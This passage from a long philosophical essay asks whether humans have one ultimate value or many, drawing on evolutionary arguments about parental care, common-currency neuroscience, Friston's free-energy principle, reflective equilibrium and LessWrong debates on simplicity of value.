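If desires often outlast the beliefs that produced them, as in Tom's example, a hedonistic parent who first helped her baby in order to feel better herself might go on wanting to help after learning that it doesn't make her feel better. Sober and Wilson's argument from disappointment would then be weaker, because she would keep looking after the baby. But she would no longer be a hedonist, since she would now want the baby to be well for its own sake. Selection could have made her an altruist without giving her an inborn desire for her child's welfare.

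### How many motives the argument would add

If Sober and Wilson's argument is sound, parents have at least two ultimate motives, their own pleasure (including freedom from pain) and their children's welfare. Either can prevail when they conflict. Sesardic describes choosing to play tennis instead of volunteering at his daughter's school, though he would give up the tennis for an emergency there. Choosing tennis on an ordinary day doesn't show that he cares about the school only as a means.

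Sober and Wilson think their argument also applies to other kinds of care, but the case for a direct desire is strongest where failing to act even once could be disastrous, as with a baby. A person who misses one chance to help a stranger, or to learn something new, usually loses much less, so a desire that depends on pleasure might serve her well enough. The argument is consistent with a parent who ultimately wants only her own pleasure and her children's welfare. To add friendship or knowledge to that list, we would have to show separately that wanting it directly was more reliable than wanting the pleasure it brings, and that the extra reliability outweighed its disadvantages.

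## Does the brain weigh everything on one scale, and would that make it one value?

A parent who cares about both her baby and her own sleep must choose whether to get up when the baby cries. Many neuroscientists think the brain makes such choices by comparing unlike options on a single scale, called a *common currency*. This scale would help cause choices, whereas a utility function only describes them. Monists may therefore hope that whatever the scale measures is the one thing people want.

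### One body, many needs

A deer can't graze and run from a wolf at the same time. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly wrote about the "behavioural final common path", the idea that all of an animal's drives must act through the same muscles. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, states the general argument that when many needs compete for one body, a single measure of value is more likely to help decide between them.

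John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 1986 that biologists need a common currency too, because explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage requires comparing different kinds of harms and benefits. Suppose a doe can expect four more offspring, and a minute's grazing adds 0.001 to that number. If the chance that a wolf kills her in that minute is one in 10,000, the danger reduces her expected offspring by 0.0004, so grazing is worth the risk. If a wolf is in sight and the chance is one in 100, the reduction is 0.04, and she should run.

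Here the biologist compares the animal's options by their effects on fitness. Spurrett points out that an animal can behave as if it had made this comparison without having any scale in its brain. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them. When it lays eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it spares them without weighing a meal against its offspring.

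So selection gives us reason to expect behaviour that roughly fits a scale of fitness, but to learn how the brain produces that behaviour, we need evidence about individual animals. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats treated a combination of the two as worth roughly the sum of its parts. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the rat's brain must represent both rewards on "a single, common dimension". A hormone that blocks one act could not easily produce this pattern, because the rats were responding to how much of each reward they would get.

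### Trading warmth for tired legs

The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that the common currency is pleasure. Cabanac (1991) describes an experiment in which people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill while researchers varied its slope from 0 to 24% and the room's temperature from 5 to 25°C. For each of 25 combinations of slope and temperature, participants separately rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found the temperature and the exercise. Cabanac added the two ratings to map total pleasure.

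In other sessions the researchers fixed either the slope or the temperature and let participants adjust the other. Participants chose a steep slope in a cold room and a level one in a warm room, and they chose colder air when they had to climb steeply. Their choices fell in the areas of the map where the summed ratings were highest.

Cabanac's subjects rated pleasure and made their choices in different sessions, so he did not infer the pleasure from the choices. But some of the choices were not really trade-offs. Someone who is hot from climbing finds cool air pleasant, so she gives up nothing by turning down the heat. Someone who accepts tired legs to keep warm is better evidence that people weigh fatigue and warmth on one scale.

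People also trade pain for money. Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, paid ten men to hold a sitting position against a wall without a seat. It began to hurt after about 15 seconds, and the pain then rose steadily. The pay ranged from 0.2 to about 7.8 francs for every 20 seconds, each rate being two and a half times the one below. The time *T* that the men held out rose with the logarithm of the rate of pay *w*:

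$$T = a + b \ln w$$

Each step up in pay therefore bought about the same number of extra seconds. If a man stops when the next few seconds would hurt more than the pay is worth to him, and the pain rises steadily, then the worth of the pay must also rise with its logarithm. Cabanac concluded that money loses some of its utility when people have to earn it with pain. (Tired muscles may also have stopped some of them.)

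*Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* found that people will sometimes accept physical pain to avoid a demanding memory task. Their aversion to the effort rose with the square of the memory load, while their aversion to the pain rose in proportion to its intensity.

These experiments make it plausible that people compare very different things by degree. They are weaker evidence that people want only pleasure, because comfort was almost all that was at stake in the climate chamber, and nobody there had to weigh it against something like friendship. The men at the wall presumably wanted the francs for what they could buy, which might have been a present for a daughter.

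### Is there a scale in the brain?

In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined data from thirteen brain-imaging studies. In such studies, researchers use a participant's choices to estimate how much she values each option, then look for parts of her brain where activity rises and falls with that value. Levy and Glimcher found that activity in one region, low in the front of the brain near the midline, tracked the value of different types of reward. They concluded that this region represents those rewards on a common scale.

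The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that the scale consists of *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a feeling. In *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023), he describes how neuroscientists think the brain uses it. When we consider doing something, the brain combines the value of the outcome with its probability and with the effort it will take. In the simplest version, an option's score is

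$$\text{score} = p \times v - c$$

where *p* is the probability of the outcome, *v* its value and *c* the cost of the effort. A restaurant meal worth 10, with a 60% chance that the restaurant is open and a walk that costs 2, scores 4. A sandwich at home worth 5, which is certain and costs nothing to fetch, scores 5.

Carruthers prefers the term "common scale" to "common currency", because largely separate networks in the brain process positive and negative valence. We can compare a bee sting with the taste of honey, but the brain doesn't seem to record them as points on either side of a single zero. If so, even a hedonist's "pleasure and pain" may be two things the brain can compare.

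Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that the brain normally uses such a scale. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (Or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), they argue that brain activity can vary with value without representing it. For example, people may pay more attention to options they like, so activity that reflects attention would also rise with value.

Hayden and Niv also argue that an animal can choose well without storing values, by learning directly what to do in each situation. A forager who finds good berries after turning left at the river becomes more likely to turn left next time. She doesn't need to store a value for berries and another for roots, and then compare them. People also use rules of thumb that don't require working out what each option is worth, such as buying the brand they recognise.

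Learning of this kind still needs some signal that things went well. If the same signal strengthens a habit whether the forager finds berries or water, her brain has a common measure for both, though it uses that measure for learning rather than for choosing. Hayden and Niv's argument is therefore stronger against a scale that the brain uses at each choice than against any common measure at all.

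Kaj Sotala, who writes about minds as collections of parts, suggests another way to do without a currency. He imagines a mind that normally wants to play games, but wants food when its blood sugar is low, wants to run away when it is in danger, and wants to freeze when both are true. The situation determines which desire is active, so the mind never has to compare the value of games and food. Selection may have favoured these rules because they worked well on average, but the mind isn't trying to maximise anything, including its chance of survival.

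The sea slug shows that real animals settle some conflicts by rule, but the number of rules grows quickly as conditions are added. Two yes-or-no conditions, danger and hunger, make four situations, and Sotala's mind has a rule for each. Twenty conditions make more than a million. A creature could group many of these situations together, but it is hard to see how a short list of rules would make a man hold a painful position a little longer each time the pay went up. So brains probably settle some urgent conflicts by rule and make many other choices by comparing degrees. There is good evidence that some choices depend on a single scale, but poor evidence that all of them do.

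### If the scale is pleasure

But if the strongest version is true and every decision is made by comparing valence, hedonism seems to follow. If a woman saves a drowning man because the thought of saving him has more positive valence than the thought of walking on, she seems to be acting for the good feeling.

In *Human Motives* (2023), Carruthers accepts the claim about the currency but rejects the conclusion. He holds that pleasure represents its object as good, much as vision represents a tomato as red. In his short account of the book, *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), he says that the pleasure of eating a ripe strawberry represents the taste as good to some degree, which makes another bite seem worth taking. Similarly, when someone thinks of saving a man's life, her pleasant feeling represents the rescue as good. She acts because saving him seems good in itself, and her goal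 is his safety.

The rival theory treats valence as a command about one's own experience. Pleasure amounts to "more of this!" and displeasure to "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself. If this theory is right and valence drives every decision, everything we decide to do is an attempt to get or avoid certain experiences. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend a theory of this kind.

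Carruthers has three main objections to it. The first is that the command is unnecessary, because pleasure carries information about what is good for an organism, and that information already explains how pleasure guides learning and choice. The second is that commands should show up in the brain areas that plan actions and keep goals active, but valence signals are mostly elsewhere. The third is that people can't help looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror were an order to have less of that experience, it should make them look away.

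The accident is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person can stare at something and still want the horror to stop. It is also risky to infer what a brain signal means from where it occurs. Carruthers makes a better point about what our feelings respond to. When we imagine a bear coming towards us, we fear the bear, not the experience of imagining it. If fear were an order to have less of the experience of seeing a bear, someone could partly obey it by shutting her eyes.

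Carruthers's theory of desire does not imply hedonism, although a hedonist could cite his wording as support. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he writes that a desire is a representation of an outcome "with pleasure built into it", and that the pleasure makes our thoughts of future events, in effect, thoughts of pleasant events. This seems to make every desire a desire for something pleasant, but on his theory, representing an event as pleasant means representing *the event* as good. A father who imagines his daughter's recovery with pleasure is picturing her well, and he need not be picturing himself enjoying it.

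Carruthers thinks pleasure represents adaptive value, which he explains in terms of inclusive fitness. He denies that this brings back a single desire to spread our genes, because pleasure doesn't represent adaptive value *as such*. A person can find a strawberry good without thinking of her descendants, just as she can see that a tomato is redder than a brick without knowing how surfaces reflect light.

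On this account, our feelings can also be wrong about fitness. A couple using contraception may enjoy sex as much as ever, and a woman who drowns saving a stranger may have felt that she was doing something very valuable. Carruthers would have to say that these feelings overestimate adaptive value, at least in many cases. But the feelings would still motivate these people, and being wrong about fitness doesn't make sex less worth wanting or a stranger's life less worth saving.

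His theory shows that people could weigh everything on a single scale of pleasure and still have other motives, such as concern for other people and a sense of duty. It does not prove that people have many ultimate motives, because a creature whose only positive feelings were about its own hot baths could have the same kind of scale. Whether people have those other motives depends on what seems good to them when they decide.

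### How pleasure can shape a desire without being its object

*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson 2016) distinguishes the usual kind of hedonism from one that gives pleasure a different central role. According to the usual kind, which Garson calls *inferential hedonism*, people want other things only because they believe these will bring them pleasure. According to *reinforcement hedonism*, people can have ultimate desires for anything, including other people's welfare, but these desires last only because they are associated with pleasure.

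Garson illustrates this with the work of the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water, and several hours later the experimenter made it feel sick. When it next had the chance, the rat went for the sugar water, since it didn't know the drink would now make it ill. As soon as it tasted the water, it felt sick and quickly lost interest.

Dickinson thinks pleasure and pain evolved to keep an animal's goals in line with its bodily needs. On this view, the rat's goal was sugar water, and the nausea weakened that goal without the rat needing a further goal of avoiding nausea. The experiment doesn't rule out inferential hedonism, because the rat might have wanted the drink for pleasure and then learned that it was unpleasant. Garson accepts this, but rejects inferential hedonism on other grounds, such as Sober and Wilson's argument about parents.

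Inferential hedonism and reinforcement hedonism make different predictions about a woman who visits a lonely neighbour every Sunday and stops enjoying it. If inferential hedonism is true, she will lose her desire to go as soon as she believes that the visits will no longer please her. If reinforcement hedonism is true, her desire may fade only after many joyless Sundays. If her desire never fades, and she gets no pleasure even from the thought of visiting, both theories are wrong about her.

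The phrase "even from the thought" makes reinforcement hedonism hard to refute. Garson includes it because people can want something all their lives without getting it, as a monk may want sex. He says that such a desire persists because the monk enjoys imagining its fulfilment, but we could say the same of almost any lasting desire. Garson does describe a finding that would undermine the theory. Some researchers think that the brain chemical dopamine strengthens desires and also indirectly produces pleasure, but that the pleasure plays no part in strengthening them. If they are right, pleasure merely accompanies the process that sustains our desires. Garson thinks the evidence is inconclusive so far.

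The claim that *only* pleasure sustains our ultimate desires is much stronger than the rat experiment supports. Emma, who still wants to obey some of her childhood rules after losing her faith, may get no pleasure from obeying them or from thinking about obeying them. The weaker claim that pleasure often strengthens desires is much more plausible, and it is enough to explain why people usually enjoy what they want.

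Even the strong claim would leave people with many ultimate motives. Garson compares a person's desires to a population, in which pleasure preserves some and lets others die out. Selection for fitness did not have to give us a desire for fitness. Similarly, pleasure could determine which of the woman's desires survive, even if she wants her neighbour's company, a tidy garden and the end of a war for their own sake.

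### Is everything an attempt to avoid surprise?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a quantity more general than pleasure. On his theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect, and everything we perceive and do reduces the error in these predictions. If a cup you expected to be full feels light, you can reduce the error by deciding it isn't full, and if you expected to be warm but feel cold, you can put on a coat.

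The quantity behind this is *surprise*. If a creature's internal model *m* gives an observation *o* the probability *p*(*o* | *m*), the surprise is

$$-\ln p(o \mid m)$$

Suppose that the model gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.9 and a dangerously low one a probability of 0.001. The surprise is about 0.1 in the first case and 6.9 in the second, so a creature that keeps its surprise low will stay warm. Friston thinks that the brain can't calculate surprise directly and instead reduces a related quantity, *free energy*:

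$$F = -\ln p(o \mid m) + D$$

*D* measures how far the brain's current guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess it could make. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Perception lowers *D* by improving the guess, while action lowers surprise by changing the sensations.

Psychologists also use "prediction error" for errors in predicting how good something will be. As Carruthers explains, when an apple tastes better than we expected, an error signal raises the value that the brain has stored for apples. We welcome pleasant errors of this kind. Friston's theory is about errors in predicting sensations in general, and it implies that we act to reduce them.

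One objection is that a creature that wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to it. People don't do this, and most would hate it. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the creature's model. Humans expect to eat, move about and see other people, so they would soon find a dark room very surprising. Only a creature whose model predicted darkness and hunger would be content there.

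This answers the objection, but it makes some predictions very much like desires. A prisoner who has gone without food for a week expects, in the ordinary sense, to be hungry tomorrow, yet he still wants to eat. To explain this, the theory has to say that some deeper part of his model goes on "predicting" food whatever he learns, and that this prediction moves him to look for bread, as a desire would.

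In fact we can turn any set of preferences over a list of options into expectations of this kind. Take any utility function *U* and let the model give each outcome the probability

$$p(o) = \frac{e^{U(o)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise is then

$$-\ln p(o) = \ln Z - U(o)$$

Since *Z* is the same for every outcome, the least surprising outcome is always the one with the highest utility. A woman who loves her friends minimises surprise by seeing them. If we reverse the sign of *U*, we get a woman who can't stand people, and she minimises surprise by staying at home. The theory fits both women equally well, so we can't use it to work out what either of them wants.

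Friston has said that the principle can't be falsified, like some general principles in physics, though scientists can test particular models built on it. If they fixed a person's expectations in advance, for example from measurements of her body, they could check whether she acts to fulfil them. But the model would then need separate expectations about her temperature, food and company, so we would again be counting several things.

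A person's actions can also lower a quantity without that being her goal. A ball rolling downhill loses potential energy, but it has no goal. To see whether lowering prediction error is a person's goal, we can ask whether she would accept other ways of lowering it. A mother whose son is missing could lower hers by coming to expect that he will never return, but she wants him found. Replying that part of her model can't stop expecting him home only redescribes her desire.

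### A price is not what we buy

Even if the brain weighs everything on one scale, it doesn't follow that humans have only one terminal value. An umbrella and a novel may both cost £8, but they are still different things. Their prices help a customer who can't decide between them to choose what to give up, but she wants to stay dry or to read, not to have £8.

Things that people want only as means also have prices. A train ticket to see a friend might cost as much as the novel. If valence works like a price, the parent's brain will assign valence to the warm milk as well as to her baby's comfort. So although having one scale doesn't show that she has only one ultimate motive, we can't count her ultimate motives by counting the things on it.

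Some things may not be on the scale at all. Spurrett notes that researchers have described "protected" or "sacred" values, which people somehow keep out of trade-offs. For example, a father who would not sell his daughter for any sum is refusing to treat her as something with a price, however high.

The comparison with prices doesn't refute hedonism, because people sometimes want money for its own sake, and a hedonist thinks we all want pleasure that way. But the experience machine offers pleasure without the things that usually bring it, such as real friends, and many people say they would refuse it. A defender of the common currency can say that the thought of a real friend has more valence for these people than the thought of the machine. That may be true, but the thing they chose would still be the friend, even if valence determined the choice.

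A common scale is therefore compatible with one ultimate motive or with many. At the level of drives, the evidence points to several. Carruthers lists things whose value natural selection has fixed. Those with positive value include eating when hungry, drinking when thirsty, orgasm, and signs that other people like or admire us. Those with negative value include injury, sickness, danger and contempt. A brain that could compare all of these would still have to respond to each of them separately, since drinking water doesn't relieve the hurt of an insult.

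## Would reflection reduce many drives to one value?

People don't approve of all their drives. A smoker who craves a cigarette, or a man who enjoys his rival's failure, may decide after some thought that they would rather not feel that way. A person could therefore have dozens of evolved drives but endorse only one value on reflection.

Philosophers often describe the relevant kind of reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after she has adjusted each to the other. John Rawls proposed this search as a method for moral philosophy in 1971. He starts from judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Suppose a woman is attracted to the principle that only pleasure matters, but also judges that it would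 be bad for her to live contentedly with a husband who secretly despised her. She can give up the principle, amend it to include real affection, or decide that her judgement about the marriage was mistaken. She then considers other cases until her principles and judgements no longer conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow and wide versions of the method. In the narrow version, a person only removes inconsistencies from her initial judgements. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept, along with the arguments for and against it, and may end up with a very different outlook, as readers of Marx or Nietzsche sometimes do. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish the wide version. So when we say a person would endorse something on full reflection, we are guessing the outcome of a process that nobody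 has completed.

### Values or mere behaviour?

Yudkowsky's godshatter argument explains why people have many drives. In *What's Wrong with Simplicity of Value?*, Wei Dai objects that this doesn't show their values are complex if their real values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Much of what looks like a value could be "mere behavior" that people would discard after enough thought. His objection is about complexity, but it applies equally to counting drives to find the number of endorsed values. The people who replied to him cared about the answer because they wanted to give an AI good goals, and if human values are simple, it might be possible to write them directly into an AI.

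One commenter asked Wei Dai whether he would discard boredom, or sympathy for other people. He said he might. He gets bored, but he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why he would dislike a future in which people enjoyed the same thing over and over, he found an aversion to things that are too easy. He suspected that this aversion came from a wish to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his preferences on that. He also wrote that if he thinks about sympathy for long enough, it becomes unclear why he would want to keep it.

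He added that "keep" and "discard" may be the wrong words. In his view, a person who reflects is creating preferences out of her intuitions, so she needs a reason to adopt each one. A woman who loves her garden for its own sake will probably go on loving it if she keeps each value until she finds something wrong with it. But if she needs a reason to adopt that value, she may not have one, because a terminal value isn't held for any further reason.

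But the same question can be asked about pleasure as about the garden. Someone who asks why she should want to feel good, and won't accept that she just does, has no more reason to value pleasure than anything else. If she applies Wei Dai's rule consistently, she seems more likely to end up with no terminal values than with one. If she makes an exception for pleasure, the exception is why she has one value left.

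Another commenter argued that a simple result is improbable from the start, because very few of the values a creature could have are simple. The human brain contains an enormous amount of accidental detail, and nobody designed it around a stated goal. Expecting it to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air molecules in a room to line up in a grid in one corner. Wei Dai replied that some of the detail clearly doesn't matter, such as the tendency of someone with Tourette's to curse at random, or exactly how easily someone gets addicted to gambling. We would need a further argument to show that much of the rest matters, especially for people who would prefer to discard it.

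Wei Dai has the stronger argument in this exchange. Air molecules move at random, but a person who reflects selects some of her desires and rejects others. A complex brain can also produce something simple, as when a child does long division by following a short rule. The opposing argument does give us a reason not to presume that reflection will end in a single simple value. It has less bearing on how many values a person will end up with, which is a separate question from how simple they are.

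### Desires that defend themselves

A more promising reply in the same thread is that many desires, such as the desire for varied experiences or for the safety of loved ones, are "self-defending". Suppose a father considers whether to stop caring about his daughter. He has to judge this by what he cares about now, which includes her. He can see that he would neglect her if he stopped caring, so he has a strong reason not to. Similarly, someone who values variety won't be attracted by a future in which she is content with one experience for ever. The smoker's craving isn't protected in this way, because she may see nothing to regret when she imagines losing it.

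One objection is that many beliefs also lead people to resist giving them up, and that this is little reason to keep them. A man who thinks the government is hiding aliens may treat the lack of evidence as proof of how well it hides them. The objection is good if we are asking what is in fact good, since the father's love would lead him to keep wanting his daughter's welfare whether or not it was worth wanting. It is weaker if we are asking what he would endorse on reflection, because his love affects where his reflection leads.

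The commenter who thought that desires defend themselves also doubted that hedonism is a less arbitrary place to stop. A hedonist has to decide whether identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether the average or the total matters, and whether storing a bigger number in a computer's memory could make its pleasure ten times as valuable. To the commenter, the desire to protect one's family seemed hardly more arbitrary than any particular set of answers. Wei Dai replied that this might show that all values are complex, but not that human values are more complex than those of a creature that only maximises pleasure. A hedonist who settled all these details would also still have only one value.

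A later commenter suggests that reflection mostly ranks desires rather than removing them. He reads funny websites when he should be writing a novel, and approves of the writing more. But once he has done a good amount of writing, he doesn't mind reading the websites. If he had removed the desire, he would have lost something he could have enjoyed later without hurting the novel.

One way to find out whether someone endorses a desire is to ask whether they would still want to be rid of it if it didn't get in the way of anything else. The man with the novel would keep his websites. Someone who is ashamed of enjoying a rival's failure would probably want to lose that pleasure even then. Many of the conflicts people notice in themselves are like the one about the novel, and show only that a person can't do everything at once.

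Reflection can still shorten the list. A man who believes he loves opera may realise that he would never go if nobody knew about it, in which case he values only his reputation for going. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo describes a more ambitious reduction, in which ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, combine into something that pursues a single utilitarian goal. For example, a woman might care separately about her neighbours, famine victims and farm animals, then realise that she cares about them all because they can suffer. By Frankena's test, her three apparent values would then be one. But Ngo's utilitarian "subagents" are only parts of a person, and the woman may have other parts. She may still love music, and she may still love her son more than strangers who can suffer just as much.

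### Letting intuitions fight

In another discussion, a LessWrong commenter called blacktrance made the stronger claim that people seem to have several terminal values only because they haven't finished reflecting. On this view, evolution gave people many drives, but a drive such as favouring one's own group isn't a value just because people have it. Blacktrance claimed that anyone in reflective equilibrium would endorse a single drive as a value.

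An opponent replied that a person can combine several values by giving each a weight, which is just as consistent as having one value. blacktrance agreed that thinking about trade-offs doesn't guarantee that people will end up with one value, but argued that it can force them to accept conclusions they find absurd, which preserve one value at the expense of another. blacktrance thought people who faced these tensions would give up all their values except one.

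There is no obvious reason why reflection would reduce many drives to one value. As the opponent pointed out, we can imagine having to choose between the happiness of bald people and the happiness of people with hair, but nobody concludes from this that we should care about only one group. Reflection does give us reason to revise rules that allow no exceptions. Suppose a woman thinks she should never lie and never hurt a friend, and a friend asks what she thinks of his terrible painting. She can't follow both rules, but to be consistent she only has to allow exceptions, and she can still care about both honesty and her friend.

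The opponent had once reflected the way blacktrance recommended. He looked for two cases that seemed to conflict, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and killing a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. It seemed right to divert the trolley and wrong to kill the patient. These judgements don't contradict each other, but the simplest principles behind them do. He went back and forth between the cases until one feeling weakened. As a result, the other feeling grew stronger, and so did the principle he had thought of to explain it.

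He later gave up this method because he thought it had several faults. He couldn't directly observe why a case felt wrong to him, so he had to guess, and simple principles are easier to guess than complicated ones. Some versions of reflective equilibrium explicitly call for simple principles. In the narrow version that *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes, the principles systematise a person's judgements "in parsimonious fashion". Scientists have a reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple, but it isn't clear why someone working out what she values should prefer simple principles.

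Feelings about an example can also come from irrelevant details. Scott Alexander noticed that doing nothing and being blissfully happy forever sounded good to him when he pictured Buddhists sitting on lotuses, and bad when he pictured drug addicts with needles. Someone who pictures the addicts may think she has found a fault in the principle that only pleasure matters, when she is reacting to the needles. The opponent added that ordinary biases, such as a preference for the status quo, affect these feelings from the start.

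He also thought that when a sacred value conflicts with an ordinary one, the sacred value grows stronger and the ordinary one weaker, and that people mostly learn from their peers which values are sacred. A person may therefore come to care less about artistic expression if she weighs it against human life, and more if she weighs it against not offending anyone.

The order of the cases also matters. The opponent started with the trolley, decided that saving the most lives was what mattered, and gradually became willing to push a man off a bridge to save five others. He thinks he would have reached a different view if he had started with the patient. Training doesn't seem to prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection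 nor expertise on the topic reduced these effects.

The order in which values clash can decide which one survives. Suppose a woman values honesty at a strength of 7, friendship at 6 and pleasure at 5. When two of these clash, the stronger one gains 2 points and she gives up the other.

| First clash | Second clash | What she is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship (6) beats pleasure (5) | Friendship (8) beats honesty (7) | Friendship |
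| Honesty (7) beats friendship (6) | Honesty (9) beats pleasure (5) | Honesty |
| Honesty (7) beats pleasure (5) | Honesty (9) beats friendship (6) | Honesty |

If she thinks first about a conflict between friendship and pleasure, she will end up valuing only friendship, although she cared more about honesty at the start. She ends up with one value in every row only because she gives up a value after each conflict. If she had started with twenty values, nineteen conflicts would have left her with one. Since this method would reduce anyone to a single value, its result is no evidence that she really had only one.

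blacktrance thought that most of these faults called only for care. Further learning would expose a principle that was too simple, and people could consider a principle apart from the pictures that came with it, and could realise that no values are sacred. This advice would help with the lotuses and the needles. It is less helpful with order. A careful person can go through the cases again in reverse, but if she gets a different answer, she still has to decide which one to trust. When the opponent asked why most people would choose a method that leaves them with one value, blacktrance said only that it makes sense.

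blacktrance thought that the one remaining value would be pleasure, because people with electrodes in their pleasure centres would like that more than anything else. But blacktrance used "values" for what people *like*, and thought that what they want is important only as a sign of what they like. That changes the question. Like Yudkowsky with his pill, a woman may refuse the electrodes although she expects to enjoy them. If she would still refuse after full reflection, pleasure isn't the only thing she endorses.

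Another commenter asked whether people would murder their own child for greater pleasure. Part of blacktrance's answer was that people can enjoy their children only if they value them in a way that makes them refuse such offers. A hedonist can plausibly say this, but it undermines the claim that reflection leaves only one value. If the answer is right, a mother who thinks that only pleasure is good has a reason to go on loving her child for the child's own sake, because otherwise she would enjoy the child less. After full reflection, she would still think that only pleasure is good, but she would approve of having both pleasure and love for her child as ultimate motives.

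### Is there one place to end up?

Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, since her initial judgements and the course of her reflection may both affect the result. When a commenter on *What's Wrong with Simplicity of Value?* raised this problem, Wei Dai agreed. He had used reflective equilibrium only as an example of what "actual values" might be, to show that the evolutionary argument was incomplete. Another participant predicted that he and Wei Dai would end up with very different values if they could freely modify themselves, because he would first protect himself against simplification, while Wei Dai would first do the opposite.

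People may diverge even if they have the same starting point. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated people who adjust principles to fit cases. Each case is a list of features that are either present or absent. A principle consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben are working out which activities are worthwhile, and consider whether each one is pleasant, real, shared and difficult. Both take dinner with friends as their model (pleasant, real, shared and easy) and accept anything that differs from it in at most one feature. They then consider a gruelling mountain rescue, which is unpleasant, real, shared and difficult. It differs from the dinner in two features, so their rule excludes it, but both feel sure that it is worthwhile. Each changes one feature of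 the model to let the rescue in. Ann's new model is pleasant, real, shared and difficult, while Ben's is unpleasant, real, shared and easy. The dinner still counts as worthwhile under both. Next they consider working out a proof alone, which is pleasant, real, solitary and difficult. It differs from Ann's model in one feature and from Ben's in three, so Ann concludes that it is worthwhile and Ben concludes that it isn't.

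Baumgaertner and Lassiter made sure that each of their ten agents would reach an equilibrium, but the agents rarely reached the same one. They could diverge even when they shared a starting principle and intuitions about cases, among other things. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria (leaving out accepting everything and rejecting everything), so two agents who each reached one at random would agree less than 1% of the time. The results show that the method doesn't guarantee agreement, but they are weak evidence about how much real people would diverge. Unlike Ben, who could reconsider the proof, the agents could never reverse a judgement about a case. This helped each of them reach an equilibrium but also made early accidents permanent.

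If reflection has many possible endpoints, we need to know which of them count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that if the right answer is simply whatever we would think at the end of our inquiry, then "maximize bricks!" would be the right answer if our inquiry happened to lead there. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to her has to decide whether reading it would be part of proper reflection or a kind of brainwashing.

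In his other example, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss typically come to see that time as the highest good. A woman who now cares about many other things learns that the machine would have this effect on her too. She may end up close to hedonism if proper reflection includes trying the machine, but may keep most of her other values if it doesn't. So whether she would endorse one value or many depends on whether we think the machine would give her insight or an addiction.

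Even if she had all the information there is, facts alone wouldn't tell her how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, and the same information could affect her differently if she learned it in a different order. A mind that knew everything might also be so unlike hers that she would have little reason to trust it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who prefers a universe of intricate flashing machines to one of happy puppies and can't explain why.

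We could instead let her choose how to reflect, but she may be torn about that too, and her choice might depend on trivial circumstances. Asking how she would choose after reflecting properly is circular, because we would already need to know what counts as proper reflection. We also can't accept every process she would approve of afterwards, because if she were successfully brainwashed, she would approve of that too.

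Some questions about what a person would value on reflection still have clear answers. Carlsmith thinks few of his possible reflective selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagree about much else. Talk of endorsed values can still be useful when it is vague which reflective processes count, just as some people are clearly bald even though others are borderline cases. Carlsmith thinks that in the end a person has to choose which of these imagined selves to listen to, and that she partly creates her values by choosing.

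We can count the values a person endorses in a similar way. Suppose a woman could reflect in many acceptable ways. If all of them would leave her with several values, she is a pluralist about what she endorses, even if the lists differ. If each would leave her with only one value, but some with honesty and others with friendship, she endorses a single value, and nothing yet determines which. If some would leave her with one value and others with five, how many she endorses is undetermined until she decides how to reflect.

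Reflection seems most likely to leave most people with several values. They would want to keep loving the particular people they love, and they can settle most conflicts between their desires by ranking them. But someone who starts out convinced that his values should be simple, and who wants a reason for everything he adopts, might well end up with one value or none. If Wei Dai thought about sympathy for long enough and still saw no reason to adopt it, he would not endorse it, however useful it was to his ancestors.

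## Can evolutionary origins discredit every value but one?

Suppose a woman learns that she thinks knowledge is good only because curious ancestors left more children. She may wonder whether she still has any reason to think so. Some hedonists hope to use this kind of doubt to discredit every value except pleasure. Their claim is about what is in fact good, not what people want or would endorse.

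### How an origin can undermine a belief

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its support once we know what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth about the matter.
3. So she is not justified in holding the belief.

If someone flips a coin to decide whether to believe that her train is late, her belief isn't justified, because the coin has no connection with the train.

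The first premise requires a process that leaves no room for anything that would track the truth, so an ordinary cause isn't enough. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't count against the theory of relativity, because Einstein also had good reasons for it.

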